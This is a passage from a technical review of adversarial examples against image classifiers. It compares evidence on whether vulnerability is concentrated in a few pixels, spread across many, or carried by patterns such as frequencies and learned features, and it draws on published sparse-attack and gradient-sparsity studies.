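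The ImageNet attack was tested on AlexNet, an early deep network with 57% accuracy in these tests, using 150 images of 227×227 pixels. Changing one pixel out of more than 51,000 changed the answer for 16% of the images. The network's confidence in these wrong answers was low, with an average probability of 23%. The search was designed only to lower the probability of the original class. Its budget was no larger than on CIFAR-10, although the images had 50 times as many pixels, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

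Changing a few more pixels made the attack succeed much more often. On the Kaggle images, changing three pixels altered the classifier's answer for 86.5% of them. Attempts to produce a particular wrong class, chosen in advance, succeeded about 20% of the time with one pixel and 41% with three.

Su and colleagues conclude from these results that the assumption made by Goodfellow and colleagues, that small changes in many dimensions accumulate into a large effect, "might not be necessary" to explain why images are sensitive to small perturbations. The conclusion depends on what "small" means. The successful one-pixel changes moved each colour channel by an average of 123 to 145 levels out of 255, about half of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues were explaining changes of a few levels per pixel, and a one-pixel attack limited to a few levels would almost always fail. The experiment shows that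 there is another way to fool a network, but not that Goodfellow and colleagues were wrong about how small changes across many pixels do it.

### How common the working pixels are

Su and colleagues infer from their random search that vulnerable pixels are "quite common" for two of the three networks, but not for VGG16. If only a few pixels were vulnerable, a random choice would rarely hit one.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) had already measured more directly how often changing one pixel is enough, in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*. They call a pixel *critical* if changing it alone makes the network misclassify the image. For each image they picked pixels at random, as many as half the number in the image, and replaced each in turn with an extreme value p that kept the sign of the original. With p = 100, almost 80% of the randomly chosen pixels in CIFAR-10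 images were critical.

That figure is weak evidence about real images, because most of these values are impossible. The networks receive normalised images, whose colour values typically lie within a few units of zero, so a value of 100 is far outside the valid range. The same paper ran the fast gradient sign method on this scale, with ε = 0.2. Across 1,024 pixels, that attack changes each colour channel by a total of 205, about twice the change from moving one pixel to 100. If changing nearly any pixel by enough can fool a network, sensitivity must be widespread, which fits the view that perturbations are spread across many pixels better than the view that a few pixels are especially influential.

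Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan acknowledge the problem with invalid values, but they also found cases where p = 1 was enough, such as an image of a cat that was misclassified as a dog. Fewer pixels were critical in MNIST digits, which they attribute to the large background. Fewer were also critical in the 96×96 photographs of the STL-10 dataset, where one pixel may matter less. For ImageNet, they had to change random sets of 50 pixels instead of single pixels.

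Their second attack kept every pixel value within the valid range. It began by testing a strong change to each of a random 10% of the pixels, then altered the five whose test changes most reduced the probability of the correct class. The next round tested only pixels near those five, and the attack continued for up to 150 rounds. On CIFAR-10 it fooled the networks on nearly all images by changing an average of 3.0% to 3.8% of the pixels, or 31 to 38 of 1,024. On ImageNet the average was 0.4% to 0.55%, or roughly 200 to 280 pixels.

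Those counts were far above the minimum. CornerSearch, the attack Croce and Hein introduced in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, first tried changing each pixel to each of the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are all either 0 or 1. This takes 8,192 trials for a CIFAR-10 image. If no single change fooled the network, the attack combined several of the best hundred, chosen at random with a preference for the highest-ranked, and raised the number of pixels until the network erred. Against a Network in Network model on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.6% of the correctly classified images and needed a median of 2 pixels. On a version of ImageNet with its classes grouped into nine, it had a success rate of 93% and needed a median of 50 pixels out of 50,176.

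A median of two pixels is consistent with the results of Su and colleagues on the original test set, where one pixel was enough for a minority of images. It is also the best practical support for the view, since an attacker who chooses well needs very few pixels. But the pixels were chosen by testing every one and keeping the best, so the result doesn't show how much worse the others were.

### A geometric argument for small numbers

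Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, suggest on theoretical grounds that the number of coordinates an attacker must change depends on the number of classes and not on the size of the image. They argue that for a ReLU network with n input coordinates and m class scores, where m is much smaller than n, changing about m coordinates should be enough to make the network assign any image to any other class.

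Suppose x is an image of a seven and y is an image of a three. Moving in a straight line from x to y changes every coordinate, and the network's ten scores follow a path from those of the seven to those of the three. The attacker wants to move the scores along the same path by changing only m coordinates of x.

1. Choose any m coordinates of x and freeze the rest. Near x, the network is linear, so an m×m matrix describes how the m scores respond to the m free coordinates.
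2. If that matrix is invertible, there is exactly one direction in which to move the free coordinates so that the scores follow the path. Move that way.
3. When a ReLU switches on or off, the matrix changes. Compute the new one and continue.
4. Stop when the scores equal those of y. The network now treats the altered seven exactly as it treats the three, although only m coordinates differ from the original.

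The argument relies on measuring a perturbation by the number of coordinates it changes, called its ℓ0 size. The attacker may need thousands of steps, but they all change the same m coordinates, so the ℓ0 size never exceeds m. The perturbation's Euclidean length can grow with every step, so Shamir and colleagues don't extend the argument to other measures.

The procedure can get stuck because, after a ReLU switches, the step computed from the new matrix may take the attacker straight back across the boundary just crossed. Letting the attacker change one more coordinate, for a total of m + 1, solves this. The attacker then has a line of suitable points to aim for and can choose one on the far side of the boundary. The steps might also shrink towards zero before the scores reach their target, and Shamir and colleagues have no proof that this can't happen.

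They tested the idea on MNIST with a small network that had one hidden layer and was 95.7% accurate. They chose the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images. By changing only those pixels, they could make the network classify a seven as each of the other nine digits, though many of the randomised runs failed. They found no adversarial examples when they used 10 pixels.

Shamir and colleagues assume that coordinates can take any real value, however large, with perfect precision, so they say their argument doesn't apply directly to images, whose values have fixed limits. They contrast it with an earlier theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that holds within such limits but requires changing on the order of √n pixels.

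If values had no limits, an attacker who only wanted a linear classifier to err would need to change just one coordinate, because a large enough change to any coordinate with a non-zero slope changes the answer. Shamir and colleagues need about m coordinates because they reproduce all m scores of the target image, which is much harder. For ImageNet's thousand classes, that would be 1,001 coordinates, or at least 334 pixels. Real attacks that only have to cause some error usually succeed with 50 pixels. The number of pixels such an attack needs depends on the valid range of values, not on the number of classes.

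The argument also does not support the idea that certain pixels are especially influential. Step 1 works for *any* choice of m coordinates, provided the matrices are invertible. If the argument applies to real networks at all, almost any small set of pixels would be enough for an adversarial perturbation.

### How few pixels standard models withstand

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives detailed measurements for standard models. Its reference attack, sparse-AutoAttack, combines two gradient-based attacks and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the three succeeds. The paper also introduces a single attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), that performs about as well as sparse-AutoAttack on most models.

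GRS starts by giving k randomly chosen pixels random colours. It then repeats the following steps up to 10,000 times.

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Use it to estimate how much each unchanged pixel could lower the margin, and how much each changed pixel is contributing already.
3. Propose a swap. Some of the changed pixels return to their original colours, and the same number of new pixels change instead. The choice is random but favours removing weak contributors and adding promising pixels.
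4. Set each colour channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1, whichever the sign of its slope favours.
5. Run the network on the result, and keep the swap only if the loss that the attack is minimising really falls.

The attack does not propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap, so it can't keep retrying a few pixels that look promising but don't work. Early swaps replace up to 80% of the k pixels, and later ones replace only one or two.

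The last step matters most, because a full-range change to a pixel often doesn't have the effect its gradient predicts. When GRS accepts every proposal, 17.5% of CIFAR-10 images survive a five-pixel attack on the standard model, compared with 6.0% when it checks the loss. On ImageNet with 50 pixels, the figures are 27.3% and 3.3%.

The next table gives robust accuracy for two standard models, both residual networks. The three-pixel figure for GRS comes from a slightly earlier version of the attack.

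| Images | Pixels changed | Share of the image | Robust accuracy, ensemble | Robust accuracy, GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 1,024 | 0.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 of 1,024 | 0.5% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 of 1,024 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | 20 of 50,176 | 0.04% | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet | 50 of 50,176 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet | 100 of 50,176 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

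The view is right that a few pixels are enough to fool a standard classifier. A standard CIFAR-10 classifier has almost no robustness against an attacker who can choose ten pixels to change, and a standard ImageNet classifier has almost none against one who can choose a hundred. Models trained to resist attacks can be considerably more robust.

The number of pixels an attacker needs grows with image size. Changing three pixels on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet leaves similar robust accuracy, so the attacker needs about seven times as many (the square root of 49) for an image with 49 times as many pixels. This growth is expected if each slope shrinks as 1/√d, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved for networks with random weights, because the number of full-range changes needed to move the margin by a fixed amount is then proportional to √d. If the weakness lay in a fixed handful of pixels, the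 number would not need to grow. The match may be partly luck, since the two models differ in architecture, training data and number of classes. The medians that Croce and Hein report, 2 and 50, suggest a much steeper rise, although their attack may have been further from the minimum number of pixels on large images.

### Does "enough" mean "the source"?

Changing a few pixels could be enough to change a classifier's prediction because most of the classifier's sensitivity is concentrated in those pixels, or because a sparse attack changes each pixel much more than a dense attack does. Comparing the two attacks' perturbation budgets shows how much the second explanation can account for.

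Take a 32×32 colour image, and let the average absolute slope of its 3,072 coordinates be one unit. A dense attack at 8/255 collects, to first order,

3,072 × 8/255 × 1 ≈ 96 units.

An attacker who changes five pixels controls 15 coordinates, each of which can move by up to 1, the full range. That is about 32 times as far as 8/255. If the slopes follow a Laplace distribution, the 15 steepest of the 3,072 are on average 6.3 times as large as the mean, so the attack collects

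15 × 1 × 6.3 ≈ 94 units.

The two attacks have almost the same first-order effect, even though the five-pixel attack changes coordinates that hold only 3% of the total size of the gradient. The next table repeats the calculation for other gradient shapes. The dense attack has an effect of 96 units in every row.

| Shape of the slopes | Average of the 15 steepest | Five pixels, full range | Five pixels, half range |
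|---|---|---|---|
| All equal in size | 1.0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Gaussian | 3.9 | 58 | 29 |
| Laplace | 6.3 | 94 | 47 |

The full-range figures overstate the effect of the sparse attack, because a typical pixel value can move only about half the full range in the useful direction. This roughly halves the total. An attacker who considers both the slope and the available range loses less. The loss is closer to 30% if pixel values are evenly distributed and the three channels of a pixel behave alike.

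The estimate also needs correcting because the attacker chooses whole pixels, not individual coordinates, and the 15 steepest coordinates may be spread over more than five pixels. This makes almost no difference if the three slopes within a pixel always have the same size. If they vary independently, changing the best five pixels by the full range yields only about 52 units.

Even with both corrections, changing five pixels has a substantial fraction of the effect of a dense attack at 8/255, and many images need far less than that to be misclassified. Under the Laplace assumption, changing the best single pixel by its full range has the same effect as a dense change of nearly 2/255, and changing it by half its range has the effect of about 1/255. One-pixel attacks should therefore work mainly on images that are already close to a decision boundary. This would explain why Su and colleagues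 succeeded more often on the noisier Kaggle images, which the networks classified with less confidence.

By the same calculation, changing 50 pixels at full range in an ImageNet image, which has 150,528 coordinates, is equivalent to a dense change of about 2/255. The sparse attack is relatively weaker on large images because a dense attack has many more coordinates to use. It still succeeds because the standard model is also vulnerable to very faint dense changes.

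Whether the chosen pixels are the source of the vulnerability depends partly on how easily others could replace them. Suppose a defender could protect the 15 steepest coordinates. If the slopes follow a Laplace distribution, an attacker would still gain 74 units from the next 15, almost four fifths as much as from the first 15. An attacker who lost the best five pixels would need perhaps one or two more pixels than before, so the classifier would be nearly as vulnerable.

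The comparison assumes that the slopes roughly follow a Laplace distribution and that they predict the effect of a large change. The second assumption often fails for individual pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* provides a rough check on the first. Partway through attacks, the kurtosis of its pixel scores, which combine slope with available room, was 20 for the standard CIFAR-10 model and 55 for the standard ImageNet model. Laplace slopes and evenly distributed pixel values would give between about 7 and 15, depending on whether the three channels vary independently. The top pixels therefore seem to stand out more than the calculation assumes, particularly on ImageNet, which supports the few-pixel view. But a handful of spikes can make kurtosis high even if they hold little of the total.

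The same paper also tested whether the effects of separate pixel changes add up. At several stages of the search, it compared the effect of swapping two pixels with the sum of the separate effects of adding one and removing the other. The correlation was 0.95 on the standard CIFAR-10 model and 0.99 on the standard ImageNet model. So sparse attacks also work by adding up separate contributions, but from five or fifty large changes instead of thousands of small ones. Su and colleagues call accumulation over *many* dimensions unnecessary, and only the one-pixel attack involves no accumulation across pixels.

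### Sparse perturbations as explanations

Some researchers value sparse attacks because they might show why a classifier fails. In *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025) argue that dense perturbations are hard to interpret because they alter nearly every pixel. Altering only a few pixels should make it easier to see what misled the classifier. They divide the changes into "obscuring noise", which hides the true class, and "leading noise", which points the classifier towards a wrong one.

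Their method starts with a dense perturbation and prunes it. An optimiser adjusts a weight on each entry to keep the attack successful, while a penalty reduces the number of entries that remain. In their illustration, a dense perturbation of an ImageNet photograph changes 150,523 of the 150,528 coordinates, and a second network labels the result a mink with 98.6% confidence. The pruned version changes only four coordinates, and the second network still labels the result a mink, with 97.9% confidence.

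The method enlarges the entries it keeps, so its result doesn't show that those four coordinates made the dense perturbation effective or that the other 150,519 changes were unnecessary. Under the paper's default settings, the dense perturbation moves each coordinate by at most 4/255. The final step can multiply a surviving entry until its size equals the distance from the coordinate's value to the nearer end of its range. That distance can be as much as half the full range, about 32 times the dense perturbation's limit.

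Even so, the size of the perturbation alone doesn't easily explain the example. If the slopes followed a Laplace distribution, changing four coordinates by half their range would have a combined effect of about 23 units, compared with about 2,360 for the dense perturbation it started from. An effect that small could change the classification of a photograph very close to a decision boundary, but closeness to the boundary doesn't explain 98% confidence in the wrong answer. Either the four coordinates had exceptional influence on that photograph or the network's response was far from linear. One picture chosen as an illustration can't establish how common such cases are.

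### How the norm shapes the perturbation

The attacker's choice of limit can decide by itself whether a perturbation looks sparse. To first order, the best perturbation under an ℓp limit, for p above 1, changes each coordinate in proportion to

|g_i|^(1/(p−1)),

with the sign that raises the loss. The closer p is to 1, the more of the budget goes to the steepest coordinates. The next table applies this rule to a single gradient with 3,072 Laplace slopes, ignoring the valid range of the pixels.

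| Limit | Size of each change | Effective number of coordinates in the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the same for all | 3,072 |
| ℓ2 | proportional to the slope | 1,536 |
| ℓ1.5 | proportional to the slope squared | 512 |
| ℓ1.3 | proportional to the slope to the power 3.3 | about 100 |
| ℓ1 | everything on the steepest coordinate | 1 |

The classifier and the image are the same in every row. Someone who saw only the perturbations could conclude that the classifier's weakness was in one coordinate, in a hundred, or in all of them.

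Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) studied this effect in trained networks in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked five convolutional and four transformer architectures on four image collections, with values of p between 1 and 2. To compare values of p fairly, they adjusted the size limit for each one until the attack cut the model's accuracy to a third of its usual level. They then measured the perturbations' sparsity, using Hoyer sparsity and the Gini index (a measure of inequality), and their smoothness, or how little they change when blurred.

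Sparsity generally fell as p rose, most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, while smoothness increased and levelled off at around p = 1.4. Both measures peaked near p = 1.3, whereas the first-order rule predicts that sparsity rises steadily as p falls towards 1. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to their use of one algorithm at p = 1 and another for every larger value.

To check, they compared the first method at p = 1 with the second at p = 1.01, where the limits are almost identical. On most models, the first method changed more pixels. The valid range also prevents the extreme outcome in the table's last row, because a coordinate can't move past the end of its range and a large ℓ1 budget must therefore be spread over several coordinates. For some transformers, attacks with p close to 1 still changed a large share of the image.

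These results limit how much one can learn about a model from a perturbation's appearance. Duhme and colleagues held the strength of the attack constant, but the pattern of changed pixels still varied with the norm and, at nearly the same norm, with the algorithm used to find the perturbation.

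## The view that the pixel is the wrong unit

Both views so far describe perturbations in terms of pixels. A third view holds that networks respond to patterns of many pixels, such as regions and textures, and are vulnerable to changes in these patterns. The same perturbation can then be spread across many pixels but concentrated in a few patterns, or the reverse, so whether it looks spread out may depend more on the unit chosen than on the network.

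### Moving a successful change to another pixel

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, tested whether a successful one-pixel change depends on the exact pixel. They ran the one-pixel attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images against two convolutional networks, the small LeNet and the much deeper ResNet. After each success, they made the same change to the original image once at a random pixel and once at one of the eight pixels surrounding the attacked one.

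| Network | Original attack | Same change, random pixel | Same change, adjacent pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 59% | 4.9% | 33.1% |
| ResNet | 33% | 3.1% | 31.3% |

The change worked seven to ten times as often at an adjacent pixel as at a random one. Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable parts are receptive fields rather than pixels or neurons. A network unit's receptive field is the patch of the image that can affect its output. Neighbouring pixels lie in mostly the same receptive fields, so changing either one should affect mostly the same units.

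That explanation is incomplete. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so the first layer's response to the change moves with the pixel, whatever the distance. The difference between near and far moves must come from the surrounding picture, which determines which later units are active, and from how the last layers weight each part of the image. Neighbouring pixels share that context, so the result still supports a role for regions, as does the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that perturbations that looked very different relied on similar regions. But two thirds of the adjacent moves failed, so the exact pixel matters as well.

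The low success rate at random pixels is compatible with the evidence that working pixels are common, because this test tried only one random pixel per image, with a change that the search had tuned for a different pixel. A 3.1% success rate still implies that, on average, about 32 of an image's 1,024 pixels would work with that same change. If the rate were the same for every image, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 22 random tries, and adjusting the colour for each pixel would improve the odds. The experiments that found working pixels to be common tried many pixels or used far more extreme values.

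Vargas and Su also compared each layer's output before and after a one-pixel change. In one successful attack on the ResNet, the change strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. Some failed changes spread just as strongly, including one that lowered the network's confidence only from 100% to 99%. A one-pixel change therefore doesn't stay local inside the network, but spreading isn't enough to make it succeed.

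In the example images that Kotyan and Vargas examined in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021), few-pixel attacks shifted the network's sensitivity towards or away from the changed pixels, while dense attacks made that sensitivity more diffuse.

### One perturbation in two descriptions

The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of cosine patterns, from broad waves to fine ripples. One colour channel of an N×N image has N² pixel values and N² patterns, so the transform loses no information. In the version that *QEBA* (2020) uses, the pattern with frequencies j and k, both above zero, has this value at row a and column b:

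(2/N) · cos((a + ½)jπ/N) · cos((b + ½)kπ/N).

Suppose an attacker adds 0.5 times one such pattern to one channel of a 32×32 image. All 1,024 pixels change, but none by more than 0.031, just under 8/255, because 2/N is 1/16. For the broadest wave (j = k = 1), the effective number of changed coordinates is about 670. The same perturbation has a single component in the frequency description.

Conversely, changing one value in that channel by 0.5 changes all 1,024 frequency components, each by at most 0.031. Both perturbations have a Euclidean length of 0.5 because the transform is a rotation, which preserves length but not the ℓ0, ℓ1 or ℓ∞ size, or measures of concentration such as the effective number.

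The same applies to gradients. If a classifier responds only to that broad wave, its gradient has an effective number of about 670 in pixel coordinates and 1 in frequency coordinates. Whether its sensitivity is concentrated therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

The third view can become trivially true if one can choose the description freely. For any single image, there is a description whose first component points along the gradient, and that component then contains all the sensitivity. The view is testable only if one description, fixed in advance, works for many images.

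The choice of coordinates also affects defences. In *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces*, Awasthi, Yu and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained two CIFAR-10 networks, limiting the change to each pixel value for one and to each frequency component for the other.

| Limit used in training | Robust accuracy, pixel limit | Robust accuracy, frequency limit | Accuracy on ordinary images |
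|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 44.0% | 27.3% | 80.2% |
| Frequency components | 11.8% | 51.9% | 74.9% |

Each network did much worse under the limit it had not trained with. The two limits allow different perturbations. If every frequency component of a 32×32 channel changes by ε, with signs that make the changes add up at one pixel, that pixel changes by about 26ε. A limit on frequency components therefore allows spikes that the same limit on pixel values would rule out.

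### Low-frequency perturbations

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) compares changing pixels with changing frequencies, using an attack that needs only the network's output probabilities. The attack picks a random direction from a fixed set and takes a step of Euclidean length 0.2. If the probability of the correct class doesn't fall, it tries the opposite step. The set contains either single coordinates of the image or low-frequency cosine patterns.

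On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a faint pattern spread across the image usually had more effect than a strong change of the same Euclidean length at one point. A step in one direction or the other lowered the probability for 98% of the cosine patterns but only 73% of the single coordinates. The attack needed a median of 582 queries to the network with cosine patterns and 944 with coordinates. In a 224×224 image, a cosine step changes no value by more than half a grey level, while a coordinate step changes one value by 51 levels.

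But low-frequency patterns didn't account for all of the model's vulnerability. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong class, the coordinate version succeeded on every image, while the low-frequency version failed on about 2.5%. The coordinate results also count against the idea that influential pixels are rare. A median of 944 queries corresponds to about 650 steps, so changing less than 0.5% of the coordinates, picked at random, was typically enough.

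Low-frequency attacks have fewer directions to search, but that can't be the whole reason they work well. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, restricted perturbations of 299×299 images to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of components in each case. One setting kept 128×128 components, about 18% of the total. Low frequencies always worked best.

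Low-frequency attacks outperformed unrestricted ones in most tests against adversarially trained ImageNet models, but had no advantage against standard models. The adversarially trained models were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the standard ones. Consistent with this, *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) found that perturbations made against an adversarially trained ImageNet model had more low-frequency energy than those made against a standard one.

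Adversarial training seems to have made these models much less vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations but left them vulnerable to low-frequency ones. A standard model is vulnerable across a wider range of frequencies, so describing its weakness by frequency doesn't reduce it to a few components. Sharma and colleagues found no advantage for low-frequency perturbations on CIFAR-10, whose images they consider too small to contain a wide range of frequencies.

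### Counting groups of pixels

An attacker can also choose a unit larger than a pixel. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack that minimises the number of changed coordinates, pixels or overlapping square windows. A plain count gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so they replaced it with a smooth penalty. Each group adds

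1 − exp(−s/2σ²),

where s is the sum of the squared changes in the group. As the attack shrinks σ, the penalty approaches 1 for any group with a change and stays 0 for the rest.

The table shows how many changes the attack made when any wrong class counted as a success.

| Images | Unit minimised | Coordinates changed | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Coordinate | 14 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel | 18 | 6 |
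| ImageNet, ResNet152 | Coordinate | 141 | 131 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | Pixel | 256 | 98 |

Which of two attacks is sparser depends on whether you count pixels or coordinates, the individual color values within each pixel. On CIFAR-10, one attack changes fewer coordinates and the other changes fewer pixels, although both fool the same network.

When the attack minimised the number of windows instead, it changed 15 pixels on CIFAR-10. These touched 146 of the 625 possible 8×8 windows, about as many as a single 5×5 block touches, so the changes were tightly clustered. On ImageNet, the clustered attack changed 666 pixels, almost seven times as many as the pixel-counting version. The attack had no penalty for changing extra pixels in a window it already used, which left little pressure to keep the number of pixels low. The higher count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the best pixels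 are scattered rather than grouped in one vulnerable region.

### Predictive but fragile features

The best-known account based on patterns comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means it helps predict the class. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Useful features that fail this test are "non-robust", or fragile. They propose that standard training uses any predictive feature, fragile or not, and that attackers exploit the fragile ones.

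To test this, Ilyas and colleagues added a small perturbation to each training image so that a standard network predicted a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned almost nothing useful.

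The new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, each class always received the label of the next class in the list, so learning from what the pictures visibly showed would have led to wrong answers. Accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both tests in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. The perturbations evidently contained patterns that help classify real images, which is hard to explain if adversarial examples come only from overfitting.

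In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed fragile features from the training data. They altered unrelated images until an adversarially trained network represented them in its last hidden layer much as it represented the original training images. Ordinary training on the altered images gave 48% robust accuracy against perturbations of Euclidean length 0.25, compared with 4% for ordinary training on the originals and 82% for adversarial training. The altered data therefore recovered only part of the robustness that adversarial training gives.

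None of this determines how many pixels a fragile feature uses. Suppose one corner pixel is white in every cat picture and black in every dog picture. That feature is robust if the attacker can change each value by only 8/255, but fragile if the attacker can repaint one pixel. A faint cosine pattern that differs between cats and dogs could be fragile to the first attacker and robust to the second. The experiments limited the perturbation's Euclidean length, which is the same in pixel and frequency coordinates, so they don't favour either description.

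In the same paper, Ilyas and colleagues prove that for two classes with Gaussian distributions, the extra loss from an attack depends only on the variances of the data along its principal directions. A direction with variance s adds (Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1, where C sets the penalty on larger changes. As in Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting, directions with little variance add the most, whether they involve one pixel or thousands.

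Crawford and colleagues provide more direct evidence about position. They made adversarial images with a limit of 16/255, then randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured them, as they had done with the training images. The network still assigned 95% of them to the attacker's chosen class. Flips and crops move a perturbation to different input pixels, so its effect must come mainly from its pattern rather than its position in the frame.

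Crawford and colleagues also made perturbations that fooled one network but were designed not to affect copies trained from other random starting weights. With these, by contrast, the network returned to the correct class for 86% of images after the same flips, crops and other alterations. Networks trained on these perturbations performed at or near chance. The authors call them adversarial bugs, to distinguish them from perturbations that use features of the data.

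Bugs are common among weak attacks. With ordinary attacks at 3/255 on a standard network, about 40% of successful perturbations barely affected the other copies, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. The feature account therefore does not cover many of the faintest perturbations. Bugs may depend more on exact pixel positions, but they also lie in sharp dips of the loss, where almost any disturbance might undo them.

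*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged perturbations from several networks and found recognisable shapes, such as a frog. These shapes did more damage than the rest of the perturbation, although they covered less area and had a smaller norm. This is evidence that the damaging part of a perturbation is concentrated in regions, but not that it is concentrated in single pixels.

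### Superposition

Another account explains how features inside a network could make it vulnerable. A network may represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in its activity, an arrangement called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. On ordinary images few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many interfering features together. If feature i overlaps a target feature by c_i and the attacker activates it by a_i, the target rises by

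a_1c_1 + a_2c_2 + a_3c_3 + …

This is the same kind of sum as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, with features in place of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such networks pack in more features when each feature is active less often. They trained 30 networks, varying how often features were active from every example to one in ten. Vulnerability generally rose with the amount of superposition, except for a dip where pairs of features shared a direction but pointed opposite ways. Adversarial training reduced superposition, which suggests that superposition and vulnerability affect each other.

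The evidence for real networks is less direct, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with different strengths of adversarial training. They fitted sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The activity of the more robust networks was easier to rebuild. They interpret this as less superposition, although adversarial training might simplify a network's activity in other ways. Adversarial images also activated 1.1 times as many features as ordinary ones after the first layer, and two to four times as many after the third block.

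If superposition is a major cause, an attack is still spread out when measured in features, with many small feature effects in place of many small pixel effects. The toy experiments can't show how many pixels an attack needs, because each input is already a feature. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes the same link between interference and attacks, also using toy models.

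### Why pixels still matter

Pixels have a special status among the ways of describing an image because the limits on a valid image apply to pixel values. Each pixel can take any value between 0 and 1 regardless of the others, whereas how far one frequency component can change depends on all the other components.

Cameras and image files also work in pixels. A faulty sensor element spoils a single pixel rather than a cosine pattern, and someone editing a file can repaint chosen pixels. Heshmati and colleagues, whose attack works with any unit, agree with Carlini and Wagner that real attacks should be measured in whole pixels, not colour channels.

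Many defences also operate on pixels. The four leading entries in a 2017 defence competition processed the image before classifying it, for example by removing noise or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. According to RBC Borealis, the laboratory behind the low-frequency study, unrestricted attacks almost always find fine-grained changes scattered across the image, which such filters can remove. But Sharma and colleagues found that the winning entry's noise filter gave the adversarially trained model behind it no extra protection against low-frequency perturbations.

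## What measured gradient distributions show

Published measurements suggest that the input gradients of standard models are spread over much of the image, and that adversarial training under an ℓ∞ limit usually makes them more concentrated. These measurements are Gini indices, Hoyer sparsity, kurtosis and histograms, taken for gradients of different quantities on different images. No published study appears to report the share of a gradient's total size that comes from its largest 1% of entries, which would show directly whether a few pixels account for most of a classifier's sensitivity.

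### Standard models

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, computed the Gini index of the gradient of the predicted class's score, averaged over 1,000 test images each from Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easy classes from ImageNet). The Gini index is the average difference in size between two randomly chosen coordinates of the gradient, divided by twice the average size. It is 0 when all coordinates are equal in size and approaches 1 when only one of many is nonzero. Coordinates drawn from a Gaussian distribution give 0.41, and those from a Laplace distribution give 0.50. Duhme and colleagues, who applied the index to perturbations, consider it suitable for comparing datasets because it adjusts for the number of coordinates.

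| Images | Gini, standard | Gini, adversarially trained | Estimated top 1% share, standard | Estimated top 1% share, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 7% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 5% | 12% |
| ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 6% | 6% |

All three standard models are close to the Laplace value. The last two columns are rough estimates that assume the slope sizes follow a stretched exponential distribution, a family that includes the Laplace case and allows longer tails. The Gini index alone doesn't determine the top 1% share. An index of 0.49 allows a share as high as 50%, but only if the other 99% of the slopes are all equal in size, which is unlikely in a trained network.

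Lunk and colleagues found flatter gradients in small two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units, trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The standard networks' gradients had a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12, which corresponds to about 2,400 effective coordinates out of 3,072. Gaussian slopes have a Hoyer sparsity of 0.21.

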